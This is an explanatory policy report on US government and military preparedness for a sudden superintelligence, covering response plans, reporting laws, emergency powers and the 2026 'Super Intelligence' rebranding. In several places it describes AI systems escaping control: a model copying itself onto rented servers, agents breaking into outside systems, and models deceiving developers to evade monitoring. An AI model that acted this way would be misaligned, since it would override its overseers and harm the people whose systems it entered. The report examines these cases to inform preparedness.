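# Government and military preparations for a sudden superintelligence: what the public record shows

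## The scenario and what counts as preparing for it

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has publicly shown that such a system exists, but many people who build or study AI think one could arrive, perhaps quickly. Governments and armed forces would then have to act before they understood much about it. Outsiders can only partly find out whether any of them has a contingency plan for this, meaning a plan made in advance that states who would do what if it happened. They can read laws, official lists of risks, budgets, audits and accounts of exercises, but not classified plans. So when a search finds nothing, there may be no plan, a secret plan, or a general plan, such as one for cyberattacks or blackouts, that officials might adapt.

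### The terms

Superintelligence is at the top of a rough scale of AI capability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* puts single-task systems at the bottom and artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the middle. AGI is an AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person. People dispute almost every part of this definition, including which person to compare the system with and what evidence would be enough. For example, a system might beat specialists in examinations but still fail to run a small project for a month.

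Because of this dispute, a government that planned to act "when AGI arrives" would begin the crisis by arguing about whether it had arrived. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, that disagreement over where thresholds lie, or whether anyone has crossed them, can block joint action.

The main reason to expect speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress may accelerate. Suppose, for illustration, that the first new generation of models takes twelve months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Five generations would then take a little over 23 months instead of five years, and the last three would take about five months in total. The halving may never happen. AI research also needs chips, electricity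 and long experiments, and automating the thinking does not cut the time these require by the same factor. But if something like it did happen, most of the change would come at the end, after a period in which progress looked fast but manageable.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. It does not require superintelligence, since a much weaker system that copied itself onto enough machines might qualify. A superintelligent system could also, in principle, stay obedient. Planners worry most about the combination, in which a system is out of control and far more capable than the people trying to regain control of it.

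"Sudden" means that days to months, rather than years, pass between the first clear sign and a system well beyond human ability. Over years, a parliament can pass laws and an agency can hire, but within days officials have only the powers, staff and contacts they already hold. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the think tank RAND, reports a common finding of RAND's work on AGI, that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes. Mengesha's team reached a similar result in a pilot study. They judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not field the ability it needed within the time a scenario allowed unless it had prepared. The team considers the results tentative, since they rest on its own ratings of 13 abilities out of a planned 65, each rated at most twice.

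Governments are discussing this in late 2026 because frontier models, the most capable of their time, have become a security concern in their own right, after a year in which companies' AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that by September people in both industry and government were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI development. Forecasters disagree about when, or whether, superintelligence will follow, and Mengesha and colleagues write that experts' AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude.

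### Three forms of the event

A government could face a sudden superintelligence built by a domestic company, one built by a rival state, or one that nobody controls. These cases require such different preparations that a good plan for one may be nearly useless for another.

If a domestic company builds the system, the government has jurisdiction. It can demand information, send inspectors, decide who may use the system, and help guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against foreign spies. The difficulty is finding out about the system, because the company knows first, may be unsure what it has, and has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Preparation for this case therefore consists largely of reporting duties, experts who can judge a company's claim, and law on what the state may do with private property in an emergency. It also has to address the danger from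 whoever controls an obedient system, including government officials. "Power concentration" is one of the four classes of severe threat in the pilot study.

If a breakthrough happens in a rival state, the government cannot send inspectors or compel anyone to cooperate. It must rely on diplomats, armed forces and intelligence reports that will be uncertain. The worst error in this case may be a false alarm, because leaders who wrongly believe that a rival has pulled decisively ahead might order sabotage or mobilisation and so start the conflict they feared. They need to have a way to check such a claim, a channel to the rival government and hardened domestic networks in place beforehand, and to have considered which responses would make matters worse.

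If the system acts outside anyone's control, the task is closer to containing an outbreak. Threats and bargains, which work on firms and states, may not work on the system. Mengesha's team describes a small version of this scenario, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. They argue that this is already enough detail to ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model, such as access to the cloud companies and authority to order a shutdown. Some of the computers might well be abroad, where that authority would not apply.

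In the first hours, officials may not know which form of the scenario they face. Intrusions by a runaway system could look like the work of a foreign intelligence service, and a domestic breakthrough would become a rival's as well if the rival stole the weights. The pilot ratings suggest that existing institutions could partly handle AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, but that governments are less prepared for loss of control and power concentration. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern is plausible because states have had cyber and public-health agencies for years but have no experience recovering software that resists recovery.

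### Kinds of preparation

"The government is preparing" can mean anything from a paragraph in a speech to a team that has practised shutting down a data centre. The table lists the kinds of preparation from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of preparation | What it establishes | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or strategy | Leaders know of the danger and chose to mention it | A duty on anyone to act |
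| Entry in a risk register | Officials judged the danger serious enough for the government's list | Any worked-out response |
| Legal power | Someone may lawfully order a particular step | Staff able to carry it out, and a decision on when |
| Named lead agency | One body answers for the response | Expertise, money, authority over other bodies |
| Written response plan | Officials worked out the steps and their order | The people and equipment the steps call for |
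| Funded capability | The government can actually do the thing | Practice in doing it with others, under pressure |
| Rehearsal | Participants tried the plan and saw where it broke | Repairs afterwards |

A risk register is a government's official list of the dangers it plans for, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. In emergency planning, a capability is something a government must be able to do in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues define it as a function paired with a target, so "contain a deployed model" is a capability, but "strengthen resilience" is not, because it has no target. They distinguish capability from capacity, which is how much of a capability a government has. Official documents often list the capabilities required without stating the government's capacity.

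The order in the table is a rule of thumb. A broad emergency power that ministers have used before may be more useful than a thin plan written to satisfy an auditor. Rehearsals range from field exercises with real equipment to tabletop exercises, in which participants sit in a room and play officials facing an invented crisis. Some of the most useful preparation may never mention AI. RAND's researchers ask which "no regret" investments could benefit societies today whether or not a new risk materialises. Being able to trace an attack and reach cloud companies at night helps a government even if superintelligence never comes. Such measures are evidence of general readiness, but only weak evidence that anyone has thought through this particular scenario.

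### Five questions, and a test on pandemic planning

The same five questions apply to any plan:

1. Have the planners named the scenario?
2. Who leads?
3. What is the trigger, the observed event or threshold that puts the plan into effect?
4. With what powers and means would the leader act?
5. Have the people who would carry out the plan rehearsed it?

These five follow from what a crisis demands. Mengesha's team argues that a government should settle long beforehand which body would respond, what powers it would have, and what resources and specialists it could draw on. The trigger is listed separately because a plan is of little use if nobody knows when to start it. Rehearsal is included because the written answers to the other four may be wrong, and practice is the easiest way to find out.

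Britain's pandemic planning, a familiar case, answered every one of these questions, as few plans for any danger do. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the planners had named a scenario. The Department of Health led, under a 2011 national influenza strategy. An alert from the World Health Organization, or reliable intelligence of a new flu virus, would trigger the response. Ministers had powers under public-health law and a national stock of antiviral drugs. In October 2016 officials rehearsed a severe outbreak in Exercise Cygnus, whose report warned that the country could not yet cope with one.

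Then a coronavirus came instead, and people who felt well could pass it on, which the planners had not anticipated. This changed what a government had to be able to do. If only the visibly ill spread a disease, officials can look for symptoms and ask the sick to stay at home. If people who look healthy spread it too, that method misses many of them, and the government needs testing on a huge scale or limits on everyone's contacts. The antiviral drugs in the stockpile were also for influenza. Mengesha and colleagues say the mismatch rendered the response ineffective. This is probably too strong, since committees, laws and emergency staff built for flu could be used against another virus, but the mismatch was a real failure. An official review afterwards recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how they depend on one another.

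Whether a plan prepares for superintelligence depends on whether the planners' picture of the event includes the features that would decide the response, not just on whether a risk register names it. Planners choose those pictures partly by habit. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once derived its list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and the list leaned towards terrorism as a result. In a plan for AI, the equivalent of overlooking symptomless spread might be assuming that some person or state stands behind every cyberattack and can be deterred, arrested or bargained with. An official who applied an ordinary cyber plan to a runaway AI system would carry over that assumption, probably without noticing. The opposite mistake is to prepare for only one very specific superintelligence scenario, which would repeat the error made with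 influenza.

### "Super intelligence" as an official American term

Since autumn 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", in two words, to mean artificial intelligence in general. The phrase is now widespread, so its use alone is not evidence of planning for a sudden superintelligence.

President Donald Trump introduced "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, where he complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. The stated reason is that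 the new name better captures the technology's promise. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the full text, describes the order as an attempt to improve AI's standing with a public that increasingly dislikes it.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already covers as artificial intelligence. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, which plausibly includes spam filters. Within days, the White House applied the term to America.gov, a portal where citizens ask questions about government services. The meaning could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects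 what current systems can do. Congress would have to enact that definition before the statutes changed.

The armed forces quickly adopted the term. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that a Navy memo extends it to operation orders and wargame documents, so a future Navy exercise on "Super Intelligence" may involve only ordinary software such as image recognition. The Marine Corps followed with a message on 23 October that left the rules on security, privacy, buying and responsible use unchanged, according to *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The Navy has also sought "Super Intelligence" concepts for laying out systems inside a planned attack submarine.

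On 13 November the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office dates from December 2021 and supplies the military with AI tools. Its best-known programme is the Maven Smart System, software for command, battlefield awareness and intelligence. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority". This would be an astonishing announcement if the term were used in its older sense, but the department also promised that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) noted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered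 rebrand* that the new name marks no new technological milestone. The change has coincided with a loss of public information. The redesigned website names only Stanley and his deputy, where earlier versions listed other officials, and spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven.

Among civilian departments, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and State now also have chief SI officers instead of chief AI officers, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, whose name follows the same usage. On 28 November Trump claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reported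 the claim and noted that the term had failed to gain acceptance.

Outside the executive branch, the older meaning is still in use. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence" in September, they meant one type of AI, and they spelled the term as one word. The spelling helps a little in telling which meaning is intended in documents from Congress, universities and companies. In new documents from federal agencies, only the contents help. If an agency did publish a plan for a system far beyond human ability, readers could also overlook it, because its title might look much like that of a memo about a chatbot.

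## Civil response plans in the United States

No published US civil emergency plan mentions superintelligence. Officials could use several of these plans against an AI system that broke into computers or brought down a power grid, because they cover any disaster or any serious cyber incident. Policies written since 2025 deal with AI more directly but rely mostly on companies to cooperate. The White House has set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, whose report in February 2027 may recommend firmer measures.

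### General plans for disasters and cyberattacks

The federal government's general guide to disasters is the National Response Framework, whose fourth edition the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published in 2019. The framework divides the work into functions such as communications, energy and medical care, each with a coordinating agency, rather than setting out a separate plan for each danger. It is always in effect, so officials can use it before they know what kind of crisis is under way. If a runaway AI system caused a long blackout, FEMA could start moving generators, food and medical teams the same day. That would relieve only the effects, and the Stafford Act, the disaster-relief law that pays for most such help, gives officials no power to make a company switch off a computer.

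The federal government has a more specific arrangement for cyberattacks, which President Barack Obama set out in July 2016 in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). The National Cyber Incident Response Plan followed that December. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to disrupt them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps victims repair their systems and warns others who may be vulnerable. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. If an incident is "significant", meaning likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, these agencies form a joint group to coordinate. The affected company stays in charge of its own systems.

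PPD-41 defines a cyber incident by its effects on computers and networks, regardless of the cause. An AI system that broke into a hospital's network would therefore qualify even if no person had told it to. The plan's severity scale runs up to "an imminent threat to the provision of wide-scale critical infrastructure services", the closest either document comes to the scenario. Neither document would cover other forms of the event. For example, a company or foreign laboratory that quietly built a superintelligence would have caused no cyber incident. The FBI's part in the plan also works best when agents can identify and arrest a culprit.

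In January 2025, CISA added an AI playbook, a short set of prepared steps for companies and agencies to share information about AI security incidents. A company that discovers an attack sends CISA a list of facts, CISA's analysts check them and warn others who may be at risk, and the participants then coordinate their response. All of this is voluntary. CISA wrote the playbook mainly for attacks on AI systems, such as an intruder tampering with a model, so it would not fit well if a model were the attacker.

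Companies share cybersecurity information partly because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them when they do. The protection covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The act expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. If it lapses, company lawyers will have more reason to advise against using the playbook.

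### The strategy Congress required for catastrophes

In December 2022, Congress ordered the executive branch to plan for dangers on the scale of superintelligence. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed as part of the annual defence law, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its list of dangers includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and ends with threats from emerging technologies. That last category clearly leaves room for AI, although the act does not single it out.

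The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess the risks, then add an annex to the government's operational plans with a strategy for keeping civilians safe and supplied in a catastrophe. Homeland Security must then test that strategy in a national exercise. These steps would answer most of the five questions, at least for the aftermath of an AI disaster.

RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. Its researchers devoted a chapter to AI, judged that the risk was likely to grow over the coming decade, and included human disempowerment, in which people lose control over their own future, among the possible outcomes. Researchers commissioned by the government have therefore taken something like this scenario seriously, but their assessment does not assign tasks to any agency. Homeland Security does not appear to have published the annex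 or announced an exercise to test it. The department may have written an annex and kept it restricted, but it would be odd to hide a strategy for feeding and sheltering civilians from the state and local officials who would have to carry it out.

### AI policy since 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes a short passage on AI incidents, which calls for planning so that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". The plan recommends that the Commerce Department work with industry to bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams, and that CISA revise its cyber playbooks to cover AI systems. These are sensible changes to the general plans and would help in a small crisis. But the passage treats AI as equipment that might break down, and it contains no steps for responding to a system that works well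 and resists the people trying to stop it.

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, focuses more on what new models can do. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer may decline, because the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

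This is the closest thing to a trigger in any of the public documents, because an identified official applies a threshold to a model's abilities. But crossing that threshold leads only to an offer of early access. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so they do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin. And because the tests measure cyber skill, the order gives no one a reason to designate a model for being extraordinarily good at AI research, although a system that strong at programming would probably be strong at hacking too.

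The order's instruction to prosecutors shows more clearly that its drafters had in mind people who use AI to commit crimes. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer" and against people who employ AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. If an AI system hacks on its own initiative, or while pursuing a harmless task it was given, there is no obvious defendant. Britain's pandemic planners similarly assumed they would face influenza, which left them with the wrong response to a coronavirus.

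Other parts of Executive Order 14409 would help whatever form the event took. Trump ordered agencies to strengthen the defences of federal networks within 30 days, and to make defensive tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies find software flaws and distribute repairs. These measures are worthwhile even if no such event occurs, and they would leave a runaway system with fewer vulnerabilities to exploit.

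*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August but decided not to publish it. This is apparently the framework the order called for, and it may include some of the details missing from the order, such as what officials would do if a test went badly. Outsiders cannot tell, so the order should not be taken as the whole of the government's preparation.

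Two more documents followed on 29 September. The executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" contains no response plan. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a commitment that Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee receive the results. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord at length. The accord's closest wording to the scenario of a sudden superintelligence is a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

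A company that kept this promise would be more likely to notice a runaway model early. But all four layers report either inside the company or to an auditor it has chosen, and none requires the company to tell the government. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could comply while checking for different things. However, the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

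The table applies the five questions to each of these documents.

| Document | Scenario | Lead | Trigger | Powers and means | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Response Framework (2019) | Any disaster | Homeland Security, through FEMA | None needed; always in effect | Relief money, supplies, staff | Regular, for other disasters |
| PPD-41 and the cyber response plan (2016) | Any serious cyber incident | FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office, each for its part | Officials judge an incident "significant" | Ordinary investigative powers, technical help | Regular, for cyberattacks |
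| CISA's AI playbook (2025) | Security incidents involving AI | CISA | A company chooses to report | Information sharing | Two tabletop exercises in 2024, while CISA was preparing it |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | AI failures that disrupt critical services | Commerce, CISA and others | None | Recommendations only | None public |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Models with advanced cyber skills | NSA director, for designating models | A classified test threshold | Voluntary early access | None public |
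| White House accord (2026) | Models that hack in unintended ways | Each company | A company's own monitoring | Internal controls, outside auditors | None public |

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August and once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Carter reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a member and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as an outside participant. The group reports to Trump and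 his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

These people could get a decision made quickly. But Trump did not explain what powers the group would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted, and the public knows its charter only through press accounts. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the group will review how the government learns of AI breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) also lists system failures and "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, among the incidents. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government.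 The review covers two of the five questions, the trigger and the powers, and could find the present answers inadequate.

The charter gives the group 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's proper role. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. However, the group did not formally adopt the charter until its first official meeting, on 15 October, and Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counted from that date, which makes the report due around 12 February. The Pentagon's separate steering committee on the future of AI must report to Congress by 31 January, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

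At the October meeting the group commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". That last topic is the closest the group has publicly come to addressing loss of control, though the phrase could equally refer to liability for a chatbot's bad advice. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches and other failures. The leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

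The group met again on 12 November. CNA reported that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and that members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. A week earlier, the Justice Department had created its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's group. Its targets, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, so this plan, like earlier ones, assumes a human adversary.

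House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer have both objected to the Force. Trahan complained that it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's objection matters more for crisis planning, because the Force exists only by the president's decision, and a later president could abolish it along with any reporting system it had built. Still, it is too early to conclude that the Force will produce no plan, since it has not yet reported and has had less than three months to work. It is also working on the part of the problem that the older plans leave out.

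### Who has to report an AI incident

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires an AI company to report that one of its models has escaped its controls. State laws fill some of the gap. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

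The Californian definition is unusual because it names the danger directly. One of its four kinds of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Because this clause requires injury or death, a model could copy itself across a continent without triggering it if nobody was hurt. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. It requires no injury, but the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer makes the initial judgement about that risk, when it has reasons to be optimistic.

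New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York's reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Fischer and Presta found that both laws use essentially California's definition, and that no breakout so far had clearly met it. That includes the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the definition excludes an incident that serious, the states may learn of the next one from the news rather than from a required report.

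SB 53 does provide earlier information. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including models the public has never seen. An official who reads these summaries closely could spot a company approaching a dangerous threshold. But the law does not let the office halt a model. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

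Some writers think a federal reporting law would be enough to deal with the incidents seen so far. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. He suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. His diagnosis may well be right for 2026, and if so, ordinary engineering discipline would prevent most breakouts. Reporting would still be necessary for a much more capable system, because officials cannot respond to something they have not heard about, but it would not settle who acts on the report.

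### What a president could order

American presidents have wide emergency powers, but Congress wrote the main ones for wars, foreign threats and shortages, not for shutting down a privately owned AI model. In 1952, the Supreme Court limited what a president can do without authorization from Congress when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. A president who wanted to shut down a runaway model would therefore need a statute that allowed it.

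The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is the usual starting point. It lets the president declare an emergency and use emergency powers in other laws, which he must specify, but it gives him no new powers over data centres or models. He can sign a declaration in minutes, so the law would cause little delay. The difficulty is finding an emergency power that would be useful in responding to a sudden superintelligence.

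The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the most flexible candidate. It lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. He could probably forbid American cloud companies from serving a foreign laboratory, or freeze a foreign firm's stake in a data centre in Texas. The act would not cover an American company's model running in an American data centre with no foreign interest in either. IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials", and lawyers could argue about whether that includes a model's published weights.

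The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require domestic companies to take government orders ahead of other customers, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. He could try to claim a data centre's computing capacity for the government, which would push other users off the machines. An order to switch the machines off would be harder to justify under a law about production, but officials have stretched the act before. In April 2020 FEMA used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used this power in a 2023 order that made companies report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

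Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close "any facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control, with compensation for the owner. For radio, another kind of national emergency is enough. Lawyers have argued for years about whether the wire provision would let a president shut down parts of the internet. A data centre is connected to wires, but its main business is computing, so its owner could reasonably argue that the section does not apply. The president might instead close the network links that serve the data centre, which would isolate a model running there but also disrupt other services that depend on those links.

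The condition of war or a threat of war would be easy to meet if a rival state had built the system, but much harder if an American company had lost track of one. A president might proclaim a threat of war anyway and leave the courts to rule on it later. This could be the right choice in a catastrophe, but the proclamation could alarm other governments at a dangerous time.

### A model on rented servers

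Suppose that on a Saturday morning an American company finds one of its unreleased models running on rented U.S. servers that the company does not control. Nobody is hurt, and nobody knows what the model is doing there.

The company has no clear federal duty to tell anyone. If it signed the White House accord, its board committee should hear about the problem. It must tell California within 15 days if it concludes that the model deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and from January 2027 it would have 72 hours to tell New York on similar grounds. If lives are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours under California's law. The Super Intelligence Force expects companies to come forward promptly, but no published rule sets a deadline for doing so. A sensible company would call the FBI and CISA at once because it needs their help. Others might spend the weekend consulting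 their lawyers first. When one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI took a month to notify the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount.

The 2016 cyber directive is the clearest guide to who would lead once the government knows. The model's unauthorised departure from the company's network probably counts as a cyber incident. The FBI would investigate, CISA would advise the companies involved, and Clayton's intelligence office would look for signs of foreign involvement. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so the White House might expect him to take over, although no public document gives the Force command of an incident. The NSA might know the most about the model's abilities if it had tested the model beforehand. A joint group could bring these agencies together, but the directive reserves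 that step for significant incidents, and without evident damage, officials might spend hours deciding whether this one qualified.

The cloud company that owns the servers can probably shut them down fastest. Its contracts normally allow it to suspend an account that breaks its rules without anyone else's permission. In a favorable case, a phone call between the two companies could end the episode before any official had found the right plan. This depends on the provider answering at the weekend and believing an unusual report about another company's software. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, were not among the six companies that signed the accord in September, though a provider would have its own reasons to cooperate.

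If the provider hesitates, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant. A partial precedent dates from April 2021, when the bureau obtained a court's permission to delete hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned mail servers across the United States, in many cases before the owners knew about it. For the runaway model, agents would have to show probable cause that the servers were connected with a crime. The main federal hacking law requires intentional access, and Fischer and Presta note that when an AI system acts by itself there is no clear responsible party. Agents might still be able to show a crime by pointing to a stolen payment card or a hijacked account. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, and a judge would have to decide over a weekend whether to accept the argument.

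The president's emergency powers are poorly suited to this case because it involves no war, no shortage of goods and, as far as anyone knows, no foreign interest. If some copies are on servers abroad, IEEPA becomes more useful for stopping American payments to the foreign provider, but an American warrant has no force over the servers. If an American firm owns the foreign data centre, officials can press its headquarters to shut the servers down. Otherwise they have to persuade another government to order the shutdown, and its officials will first want to know what the model is and why they should believe the Americans.

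## The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

No published document from the US armed forces or intelligence agencies sets out what to do if a superintelligence suddenly appears. Congress has ordered a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for AGI, and the committee's report is due at the end of January 2027. The other public documents are mostly about adopting AI quickly and keeping the military's own systems reliable. However, the military keeps most of its contingency plans secret, so outsiders know less about its preparations than about FEMA's.

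### How the armed forces write a contingency plan

By law, the Secretary of Defense writes guidance on what the armed forces should plan for, and the president approves it. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, turns the guidance into assignments for the 11 combatant commands. Each command covers a region, such as the Pacific, or a function, such as cyber operations. Its staff write its assigned plans and send them to the secretary's office for review.

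Commands write plans at four levels of detail. The last column of the table is hypothetical and shows what each level might contain in a plan for an AI breakthrough in a rival state.

| Level | What the command writes | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's estimate | A short analysis with several courses of action | Ways to check the rival's claim, protect American networks and avoid a panic |
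| 2. Base plan | One course of action, the main forces and a rough timeline | Cyber Command isolates the most important military networks within a day |
| 3. Concept plan | An abbreviated full plan, with annexes on selected subjects | An annex on how commanders would talk if they could not trust their usual systems |
| 4. Operation plan | A complete plan with all its annexes, usually including a schedule for moving units and supplies | Named units, places and times for each step |

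An estimate would show that somebody had thought about the scenario, but the estimate would need much more work before anyone could carry it out. If no plan fits a crisis, staff write orders as events unfold and borrow what they can from existing plans.

Officials classify most plans because an enemy who read one would learn which units would move, how quickly, and what they lacked. In April 2020, however, the magazine The Nation published a 2017 draft of Northern Command's pandemic plan, which had warned of shortages of masks and ventilators. The draft shows that the military plans for dangers that involve no enemy. It also plans for imaginary dangers as training. In 2011, trainees at Strategic Command wrote a plan for defending the country against zombies, a scenario they chose so that nobody would mistake the plan for real policy. If a plan for fighting a superintelligence ever leaked,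 readers would have to determine whether it was a real plan or a training exercise.

### The committee Congress ordered

The annual defence law for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, is the clearest public sign that American lawmakers want the military to think about AI beyond human ability. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee whose duties include artificial general intelligence (AGI). A Senate bill from July 2025, U.S. Congress' *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, would have put AGI in the committee's name, but House and Senate negotiators chose "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" instead, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

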